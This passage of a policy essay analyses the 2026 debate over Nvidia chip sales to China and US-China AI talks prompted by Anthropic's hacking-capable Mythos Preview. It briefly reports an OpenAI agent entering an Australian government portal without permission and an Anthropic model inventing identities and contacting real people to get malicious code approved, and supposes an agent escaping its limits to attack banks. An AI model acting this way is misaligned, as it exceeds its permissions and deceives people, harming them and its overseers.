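Lock-in also requires that customers be free to choose their chips, and in China the government influences that choice. Huang told Stratechery he was not surprised that Beijing was obstructing Nvidia's sales, because China naturally wanted its own technology stack. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to step in whenever Nvidia's sales threaten Huawei's growth. If he is right, Nvidia can sell in China only as long as its sales don't hurt Huawei, and China gets the compute in the meantime. This is a bigger problem for Huang's argument than the iPhone, because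 it applies no matter how hard it is to move software from one chip to another.

Huang could reply that the controls helped Beijing. A Chinese company that may lose its American supplier at any time has reason to switch, whatever its government wants. Huang told Patel that the controls had sped up China's chip industry and forced Chinese AI developers to focus on domestic designs, and he thought it was "not too late" to undo some of this. The speed-up is plausible, but it is much less clear that developers would return to American chips after doing the work of switching. If lock-in is as strong as Huang says, many of them would not.

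### Anthropic's three kinds of chip

Patel's best example against lock-in was Anthropic, which runs its models on Nvidia's processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang replied that models do not run better when moved to a different kind of chip and that "a lot of work has to go into it". Earlier in the interview he had called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", and said it accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium.

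Anthropic's case is not quite unique, since Google trains its own Gemini models on TPUs, as Patel had pointed out. Huang's explanation of how Anthropic came to use other chips also weakens his argument. The young company needed billions of dollars, more than he thinks venture capitalists would have risked. Google and Amazon invested the money, and in return Anthropic used their chips. Huang regretted that Nvidia had been unable to do the same, and Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic too. So an outside investor with enough money could get one of the world's best labs to use other hardware despite CUDA, and the Chinese state could be such an investor.

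Huang's argument is stronger for smaller users. He told Patel to think of the Middle East and the global south, where people will use a model as released. A company with no engineers to rewrite the low-level code will probably buy whichever chip runs the model best without changes. Lock-in is therefore likely to be weakest for the few labs that could build something like Mythos Preview, and stronger for the many companies that only run models. This gives some support to Huang's worry about standards abroad, but much less reason to think that selling chips would keep China's leading labs dependent on the United States.

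Even the smaller users may not stay locked in for long. Patel noted that a computer can easily check whether low-level chip code is correct and fast, which makes writing it a good task for AI. Huang said that Nvidia already used "a ton of AI" to write such code. If AI can cheaply convert code to run on a different chip, it matters less which chip the code was originally written for.

Patel also asked how Chinese chips at 7nm could win customers abroad when Nvidia would by then be making its own at 1.6nm. Huang said this put too much weight on manufacturing. According to him, transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, and nearly all of the fifty-fold gain came from design and software. This is a good answer on manufacturing, but the design and software belong to Nvidia. Huawei would need something comparable before a buyer in India had much reason to prefer it. It would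 also need enough chips to export, and Wildeford put its output at between 1% and 4% of demand in China alone.

Patel and Huang were mostly worried about different periods. The hacking danger Patel described would come within the next few years, while Chinese labs are catching up. The danger Huang described would come later, because China's chip industry would first have to be able to supply the world. When Patel spoke of "a few critical years", Huang said that in that case it was even more important for the world's models to use American technology during those years, which does not answer the point about hacking.

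### Other arguments for selling

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, makes a bolder version of the stack argument. According to Mowshowitz, who rejects it, Sacks argues that if Nvidia's chips and CUDA dominate in China, American models and applications will come to dominate there too, because all the layers work as one system. DeepSeek, which used Nvidia's chips to build a Chinese model that competes with American ones, is a counterexample. Huang's case does not depend on this claim, because he welcomes any foreign model that runs best on American hardware.

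The Trump administration allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, an older chip, but only in limited numbers and after it fills American orders. These terms are close to Huang's own concessions. They make sense if the US should limit China's compute but keeping Nvidia in the Chinese market is worth letting China have some more of it. Nusca reports that Huang had lobbied for months and met Trump a few days before the decision, so he may have influenced the terms.

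Phillips (2026), an investor, sums up Huang's case in *Nvidia* as the claim that blocking sales sends Chinese spending to Chinese chipmakers and costs American companies billions. In April, however, Nvidia could not make enough chips for its existing customers, so selling to China would have meant selling fewer chips to others, for about the same income. Huang expects any shortage in the supply chain to ease within two or three years, after which sales to China would add much more to Nvidia's income. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* examined each of Huang's layers and found that only Nvidia and its American rival AMD would gain commercially from exporting AI chips.

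Kantrowitz thought Huang had left out his best argument, perhaps because it would have offended Beijing. The argument is that American values are more likely to end up in AI models if the whole world uses American technology. This is appealing, but it is hard to see how it would work for chips. A model gets its values from its training data and the people who train it, and a Chinese lab controls both, whoever made the processors.

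One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested another reason for selling the chips, one that Huang could not give publicly. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and a war would probably shut down the factories there. If China could buy those chips, it would have one more reason to avoid a war. Sales might well make war less likely, though nobody in the discussion tried to show that chips are a major factor in Beijing's thinking about Taiwan.

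ChinaTalk opposes the sales, but it also gives a reason to think they do less harm than Patel fears. New military technology does the most damage when it first appears, before the other side adapts. Governments can defend against AI hacking by disconnecting important networks from the internet or splitting them into separate parts. ChinaTalk argues that a lead in software does not last long, and that even a much better Mythos could not keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Adaptation reduces the harm from selling chips but does not remove it, because networks are still exposed until somebody secures them.

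### How people received the interview

Most published assessments were unfavorable to Huang. Smith thought he made some important points but contradicted himself, for instance by saying that China had plenty of compute and then that its researchers write clever algorithms because they are short of it. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, thought Huang had admitted that he only cared about selling more chips. Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, agreed with Huang that keeping a rival country dependent on American technology is useful, but thought he was far too dismissive of the danger of arming it now.

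However, Kantrowitz writes that part of the tech industry thought Huang had stood up bravely to a needlessly hostile interviewer. ChinaTalk said Patel would have won a formal debate, but that people should still take Huang seriously. It quoted a pseudonymous writer who argued that Huang's gift is for making the right move, and that he is just worse than essayists at producing tidy arguments. Even if that is a good reason to trust him about the chip market, it is a poor reason to trust him about hacking, and ChinaTalk itself calls national security his blind spot.

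Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, thought he could predict whether people would side with Patel from whether they expected the leading labs to reach superintelligence, or something near it, within a few years. Mowshowitz and Dean Ball, a policy writer who calls himself an accelerationist, both thought that Mythos Preview had changed this, because believing that AI matters strategically is now enough reason to side with Patel. Ball was sorry that Huang had argued so badly. He says young AI policy researchers can hardly get a hearing unless they support export controls, and he thinks this uniformity is unhealthy. If he is right, the number of critics who sided with Patel is weak evidence that Patel was correct.

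In November, press allegations about Huang and a suspected Chinese agent changed how people heard the case for selling chips to China. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) that ordinary self-interest had once explained his advocacy, but that the explanation was now murkier and his case had lost its force whether or not he was right. That may be correct as a political prediction, but the allegations don't make the arguments about lock-in any better or worse than they were in April.

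### Dialogue with China

Huang told Patel that, to address the hacking problem, American and Chinese researchers should talk to each other and the two countries should agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk called this "willfully naïve". It recalled that President Obama had sought limits on hacking from Xi Jinping and that the truce lasted perhaps three months. Mowshowitz favours talks but asks how anyone would check that China was keeping its word. He adds that Chinese labs publish their models, so North Korea could still use them for hacking even if China kept its promise.

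Talks do not require chip sales, either. The United States could hold talks while keeping its export controls, unless the controls make China unwilling to take part, as Jeffrey Ding fears they will.

Huang kept to this position. At a press briefing in London in October, he said Nvidia should "absolutely" work with Chinese AI companies on the technology's risks, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋：英伟达在AI安全上“绝对必须”与中国公司合作* (2026). He said he spoke with many researchers in China and had urged Britain to seek more dialogue too. In another interview that month, before he briefly gave up his post in November, he called China a rival and not an enemy. EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* noted that he did not say what might change his mind about selling chips to China.

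He also said in October that he would stop supplying any customer who was developing unsafe AI. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) reports that he would talk to the customer first, and that he thought current fears about safety were overblown. The threat would matter only if losing Nvidia's chips would hold the customer back, and in April he had denied that it would hold China back. Still, the threat suggests a better argument for selling than most of those he gave Patel: a country that depends on American chips risks losing them if it misuses them. That would work only if Chinese labs came to depend on Nvidia, and if someone in America could find out what they were building and was willing to cut them off.

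## Trump's statement on AI guardrails and the talks that followed

On 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump took questions from reporters on Air Force One as he flew home from a summit in Beijing. When a reporter asked what he wanted to get done on artificial intelligence, Trump said the United States was leading by a lot and China was second and very strong. He said he and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

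When the reporter asked what kind of guardrails, Trump said, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." He praised what AI could do for medicine and the military but said it also had "some drawbacks". He said the two countries would probably work together, and then, more firmly, "We're going to work together." When the reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he answered, "Could be, yeah. Could be." Nobody mentioned Mythos Preview in the exchange, which appears in a transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026).

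Trump went from "possibly" to "going to" within a few sentences, and only the reporter named any risks. It would be a mistake to cite his remarks as a promise to limit AI hacking. He had been more careful about nuclear weapons a few minutes earlier. When a reporter pressed him on what Xi had committed to, he did not want to say that anybody had committed, only that they had "a very good understanding". His remarks about AI probably also described an understanding rather than a commitment.

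Later in the conversation, a reporter asked Trump whether he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi. Trump said that he had, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. "You know, what they do, we do too," he said. Asked about code that China is suspected of hiding in American infrastructure for use in a conflict, Trump said first that nobody knew this, then that it was very possible, and that America was "doing things to them" as well.

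These remarks matter more for Mythos Preview than the ones about guardrails. A guardrail against Chinese state hacking would have to stop something Trump had just described, with little apparent concern, as normal behaviour on both sides.

### How Mythos Preview put AI on the agenda

Trump's officials had connected the model to the trip before he left. On 10 May, the Sunday before the summit, they told reporters that he would probably discuss AI with Xi. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, one official said the aim was to open a conversation and see whether the two countries should have a channel for AI matters. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star, links the idea of a channel to Anthropic's announcement about the hacking risk from Mythos.

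The announcement had also unsettled American policy at home. Axios reported that the White House went back and forth for a month over how to regulate the release of such models, after denouncing such regulation for more than a year. Banks were urgently repairing their networks. Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, that officials worried criminals or terrorists would use the model to disrupt financial markets.

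In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of the Brookings Institution call Anthropic's announcement the turning point for people who wanted to restart talks with China. The reporting from May supports this view, but it does not show that the two leaders discussed the model itself, and Trump's answers on the plane give little reason to think they went into detail.

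### What the two sides agreed in Beijing

A day before Trump's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more specific. In a CNBC interview that aired during the summit, he said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" (groups outside government, such as criminal gangs and terrorists) from getting hold of the most powerful models. Bessent also said the Treasury was working with the eleven largest American banks to make sure they patched their software, and would go on to regional and community banks.

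His protocol was much narrower than the word "guardrails" might suggest. It did not cover either government's own hackers or limit what either country could build.

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report this, thought the agreement was significant and had received too little attention.

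Reports gave different impressions of how much the leaders had settled. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that they had agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The Bloomberg report said only that Trump had discussed the subject with Xi. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the technology issues.

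These accounts are consistent. The leaders agreed to hold talks but did not agree on any guardrails, and there is no sign that anyone signed a document about AI. Reports of an "agreement" are accurate only if they mean the agreement to meet. The summit did not limit what AI either government could build, test, release or use. The leaders announced no date or list of subjects for the talks.

Specialists disagreed about how much to expect from this. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising and that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic setting. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum at Stanford University, expressed more doubt that the new channels would achieve much.

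### The September talks and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held the first talks as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September and described the exchanges in the consultations as candid and constructive. Three days later, China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024.

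The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, spoke at some length about tariffs and the new trade and investment councils. His only comment on AI was that the dialogue had taken place. He did not mention who attended or whether they discussed hacking.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. By 26 September both governments had published their results in nearly the same words. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. They also agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

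ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and Chinese versions. The main difference is that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the word AI, and his administration uses "SI" for the technology as a whole, so the term does not limit the talks to machines far more capable than people. The White House also expected the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November.

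As written, the September texts commit the two governments to one more meeting and to setting up a means of contact. They do not oblige either side to report an incident, reply to a report, test a model before release or keep a model away from criminals. The protocol that Bessent had promised in May appears in neither version. The closest thing to it was Xi's remark to Trump on 24 September that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

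The channel is the most concrete result of the talks. When to use it is much less clear than with a nuclear hotline, to which a ChinaTechNews.com headline compares it. An AI incident could be a stolen model, an attack by criminals, or a system causing damage nobody asked for. The article describes two cases from the summer. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, and an Anthropic model in a British security test invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. It isn't obvious that Washington would have contacted Beijing about either case.

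EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A channel can be useful without public rules, and governments may have good reasons to keep them private. But until the two sides agree on what counts as a serious incident, each can decide that an embarrassing one does not qualify.

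ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stable relations last beyond the two leaders' friendship. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the AI channel does, because a hack of a military network would probably alarm military leaders first.

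### Second thoughts about guardrails

Trump had spoken of guardrails in May, but by September he was less keen on them. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he approved the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In the meantime, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly quit Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then all called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China, although he still wanted to stop it from becoming the dominant power in AI. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. The Chinese leadership and media close to it called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to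 help the United States.

Each government suspected that talk of limits was a trick to benefit the other. Both had softened their tone by the time of Xi's visit, and they could accept a channel for communicating about incidents without giving up that suspicion, because it would not slow either country down.

Guo told reporters on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue and similar forums. He also said that China valued the United Nations' central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The two governments differ on the UN's role, and their disagreement became public in November.

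### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He had promised best practices in May, and in November he still described them as a future step.

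Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies (APEC). It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and much mutual praise, with the disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions again.

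Trump and Xi took different public positions on AI. Trump told the APEC leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control".

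Trump's and Xi's positions are less opposed than the headlines suggest. Trump objected to worldwide regulation, while Xi asked for coordination between the two countries, which Trump had accepted in September. A government can want a telephone line to Beijing while opposing United Nations rules. Xi also conceded nothing by calling for coordination in general terms, since he did not offer in the readout to restrict any Chinese model or let anyone inspect one.

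### Humans and military decisions

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it. AsiaOne published Reuters' report on the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

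Bessent put the agreement in three ways during the interview, and they are not equivalent:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the third version, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice to software. Whether the agreement applies at all to a model like Mythos Preview depends on whether a cyberattack counts as a military operation. That is unclear, and in either country an intelligence agency might carry out the attack instead of the armed forces.

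The Chinese readout doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with what Bessent described, but it is about AI in general. A readout can leave out a real agreement, so the omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong. Still, the public evidence for the military understanding comes only from the US side, and from a Treasury secretary rather than a defence official. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

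There is a precedent from 2024, when President Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government already thought the restraint was wise for its own reasons, and they only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. Bessent's version covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it too seems to be a shared description of what each side says it intends to do anyway. If either side changed its mind, the other would have no agreed way to find out.

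It is unclear whether the AI exchange planned for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. By early December, there had been no clear public report of a separate round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The case for modest talks

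Most supporters of dialogue do not expect a treaty, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue against seeking one. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of dangers: hacking; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. The experts would compare ways of testing models before release and keeping them under control afterwards, without either government having to trade concessions.

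Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls such steps "parallel". If Chinese officials learn a better way to test whether a model can write exploits, they can use it to protect China whatever the Americans do. The same is true for American officials.

Parallel steps, which each country takes for its own benefit, do not require either country to check on the other. Every more ambitious plan does, because a country that limits its own AI only because its rival has promised to do the same needs to know whether the rival is keeping that promise. However, parallel steps cannot produce any restraint that a government would not have chosen alone, and that includes limits on state hacking, the restraint people most want from Beijing and Washington.

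Others want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would seek safety agreements that place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, model theft and autonomous military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious at this stage, because the two governments first need to build a minimum of trust. The incident channel and Bessent's military understanding have since taken a small step towards Triolo's idea, but without the red lines on hacking.

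They also want to keep export controls out of the talks, and McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees. The events of 2026 give only limited support to Jeffrey Ding's worry that the controls discourage China from cooperating. China joined the dialogue while strict controls were in force, and Xi called for more coordination three days after Washington tightened them. It is harder to know whether Chinese officials hold back useful information because of the controls. The September talks did not follow the Brookings advice to keep the issues separate very closely, since they took place during tariff negotiations.

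Jensen Huang also wants talks. Semafor asked three senators about the idea after the May summit, and their views did not split along party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, backed the administration. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was very wary because he doubted China could be trusted and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

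### Whether the American lead makes talks possible

Bessent told CNBC in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI, and that he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy paper. If they are right, restricting China's access to chips and holding talks with it support each other.

The theory makes some sense, because a country that is behind in AI has more to fear from the leading country's models and more to learn from its experts. It also fits the events of the autumn, when Xi asked for coordination and Trump was reluctant.

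But that reluctance is also a problem for the theory. Trump gave American leadership as his reason for not adding guardrails. The lead that may bring China to the talks also gives the United States a reason to offer very little once they begin. In May, Bessent said America would put its best practices and values into the arrangements and then "roll those out to the world", which hardly describes a bargain between equals. China, which wants the United Nations at the centre, is unlikely to see its role that way.

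A lead in AI may help start talks, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make them productive. The 2024 Geneva meeting is some evidence of this too, since it went badly even though American companies were generally ahead then as well.

### Doubts about China's purpose

Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council think tank, thinks AI is dangerous enough that the United States should talk to China about it. But she told reporters that during the Biden administration, China used such talks mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent foreign ministry officials with no technical knowledge of AI.

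MacCarthy and Schonander give a similar account of the Geneva talks. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team of technical experts. The Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Both accounts are American, and Chinese participants might remember the talks differently, but the two accounts agree on what went wrong and come from people who want talks to succeed.

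Hart proposed judging the new round by whom China sent. In July there were rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership. Sending him would have shown that China took the talks seriously as politics, which was not what Hart was asking about. The public accounts of the September session don't describe the delegations, so they don't settle the question.

Chow reports that some former officials favor talks partly because Washington would gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Hart describes the same exchange, with China doing the learning. Which side learns more will depend on whom each sends and how freely those people speak. Experts have more to give away than diplomats, which complicates the case for the United States sending its best people. That risk is also a reason to start with testing methods, which are useful to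 the other side but don't reveal what one's own models can do.

### Doubts about checking

Zvi Mowshowitz asked of Huang's proposal how anyone would know whether China was keeping its word. The same question applies to the governments' talks, and it is especially hard to answer for hacking. Unlike a missile silo, which is large and stays in one place, a model is a set of files that someone can copy in secret. From outside, a data centre full of chips looks much the same whether it is being used to answer customers or to search for software flaws. Even a country that catches its rival's hackers may not be able to prove which model they used.

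Obama's short-lived truce with Xi on hacking was about something definite, but none of the steps taken in 2026 includes a promise about hacking that either side could break. A lack of verification has therefore not yet been an obstacle. It will become one if the talks ever move from exchanging views to setting limits.

The incident channel can do some good without inspections, because governments would sometimes want to use it. If an American company's AI agent escaped its limits and began attacking Chinese banks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and Washington would have a strong reason to explain quickly. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. Regular contact beforehand might help it do so, which is a better argument for the dialogue than most of the others made for it.

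### A common interest in stopping criminals

Bessent's original aim, keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists, looks like the easiest for the two countries to agree on. Chinese and American organisations run much of the same software, including Linux, so a gang with a model like Mythos Preview could rob both. The two governments also appear able to work together against criminals while competing over nearly everything else. In the September statement they reported that their police had jointly solved several drug cases and caught dozens of suspects, and in Shenzhen Xi said that cooperation against online fraud had also brought results.

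Drug cases are easier, however, because neither government needs the chemicals for its own spying, whereas both want software flaws. Axios noted before the Beijing summit that each country was testing what advanced models could do in attacks, possibly against the other. The National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic espionage, was already trying out Mythos. According to Anthropic, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude.

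Spies can usually exploit the same software flaws that criminals can. If American officials tell their Chinese counterparts about a flaw so that both countries can patch it, they give up a way into Chinese networks and may reveal how they found the flaw. Chinese officials face the same choice. The more flaws a model finds, the more each side has to lose by sharing them.

China's open models pose a second difficulty, because anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards. The surest way to keep a dangerous model from criminals is not to publish it. MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to leave out limits on publication, because Beijing would see them as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies and because the Trump administration also encourages open models. This is sensible diplomacy, but it excludes the most direct remedy. They instead suggest joint research on making open models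 safer, which they admit is an unsolved problem.

The two governments would also have to agree on who the criminals are. States sometimes use hackers they can disown, and Beijing could call a group a criminal gang while Washington considers it an arm of the Chinese state. If Washington then asked Beijing for help stopping the group, it would in effect be accusing Beijing of involvement.

The shared interest can probably survive all this in a few areas where helping the other side does little harm to one's own. The two governments could compare ways to protect a model's files from theft, since neither wants a third party to have them. They could also warn each other when a gang has stolen a model. Such a warning would embarrass the country that lost the model, but it would not take away any of that country's own ways into foreign networks.

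## China's pursuit of its own Mythos and its own chips

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and no Chinese company joined Project Glasswing, so people in China had to judge Mythos Preview by what Anthropic published. Most of those whose reactions reached English readers in April believed the company's claims, but they disagreed about its motives and about how much trouble China was in.

### First reactions in April

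ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated a handful of early articles, too few to show how common each view was. ChinaTalk found few writers who loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. Some Chinese users call Claude the "anti-China AI" because of Dario Amodei's opinions, but many Chinese programmers still like it.

A pseudonymous writer in GeekPark, a technology outlet for entrepreneurs, defended Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. The writer argued that Anthropic was betting that news of the threat would make people improve their defences, while a release might set off a disaster, but added that nobody yet knew whether the bet was right.

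Founder Park, which belongs to GeekPark, was more suspicious. It joked that Amodei was running a protection racket, in which customers wired money to Anthropic and the company decided whom to protect first by how much they paid and how good their values were. Its serious worry was that labs that are behind learn a lot from the best models on public sale, partly by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). If the leaders stop selling their best models, the others may not even find out how those models work. The worry was reasonable, but the best models were not withheld for long. By June Anthropic had released a newer model, Fable 5, which had foreign customers until Washington intervened.

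A security researcher using the name Wen'an told the consumer technology outlet X.PIN that the published flaws would not empty anyone's Alipay account. Wen'an was more worried that people with little skill could now carry out attacks that used to take experts months. Wen'an also thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC gave the bleakest assessment. Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. The analysts wrote that Glasswing's members could use the model to find and repair those flaws, while Chinese security companies had to search without it.

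IDC's worry is only partly justified for shared software. When a Glasswing member repairs Linux, the patch is public, and a Chinese bank can install it on the same day as an American one. Until the patch appears, the Chinese bank is worse off because members know about the flaw and it does not. The worry is stronger for programs that only Chinese organisations use, because Glasswing members have little reason to repair them.

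### Zhou Hongyi's deterrent

The best-known Chinese call for an equivalent to Mythos came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. On 24 June he told a security conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon" and that China had to develop its own, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. In the same speech, he pitched his company's product as an equivalent, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026).

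Zhou argued that nuclear war has never happened because both sides had the weapons and deterred each other. He thought deterrence worked the same way in hacking, so China needed a deterrent equal to America's. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes the argument and points out that nobody can verify 360's claims about its tools without independent tests.

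The two tools are named after a famous martial arts story. Tulongfeng searches software for flaws, and Yitianzhen helps defenders respond to attacks, according to Quartz (2026). Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that Zhou said China needed a team of specialised AI agents instead of one extremely powerful model like Mythos. That conclusion is convenient for a security company, because it can assemble such a team without training one of the world's best models.

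360 was already using AI to hunt for software flaws in April. Eugenio Benincasa, an ETH Zurich researcher who wrote a report on the company's work, said in Insurance Journal's *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) that some of its claims might be overstated but that the underlying abilities were maturing. He also worried about Chinese law, which requires security researchers to report flaws to state agencies that can use them for break-ins. Jeffrey Ding's caution about how vague those rules are applies here too, but a Chinese tool sold for defence could still end up supplying flaws to the state's hackers.

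Zhou also argued in his speech that Mythos had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper, and had in effect "democratised" cyberattacks. This does not fit well with his first argument. If he is right, deterrence covers only part of the danger, because Beijing can threaten to retaliate against Washington but can do little to deter a gang it has not identified.

He also called the United States "astute" for setting up Glasswing, which suggests a better reason for China to want such a model. Chinese companies could use it to fix their own software, even if it deterred no one.

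### What officials have said

In public, senior Chinese officials have mostly talked about the risks of AI in general. Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister at the state planning agency, said in June that China would manage risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on regulating AI. In July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China needed laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans for AI, and must prevent its misuse. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes both men, and neither mentions Mythos in the quoted passages.

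Chinese officials' views of Mythos are known only second-hand. Bloomberg reported in August, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials feared the United States would use the model as an offensive weapon. They also resented that Anthropic denied it to China even for ordinary purposes, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which retells the Bloomberg report.

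Chinese officials were preparing responses in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies first. According to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, they might impose sanctions or put American AI companies on a restricted list, but had no immediate plan to act against Anthropic. A listing would do Anthropic little harm, since it does not operate in China. The report appeared shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, so whoever spoke to Bloomberg may also have been bargaining.

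At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to let China use Mythos, but they refused. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, in which private experts discuss matters that their governments may later take up. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, drawing on the New York Times, says that the request alarmed the White House and that American officials were almost certain Beijing had approved it.

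That is an American inference about a private conversation, and it does not show that the Chinese government asked. It is consistent with the resentment Bloomberg described. A request would have made sense whether Beijing wanted the model for defence or attack.

### License, restrict or release

In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk published three stories about an imaginary Z.ai model to explore what Beijing would do when that happened.

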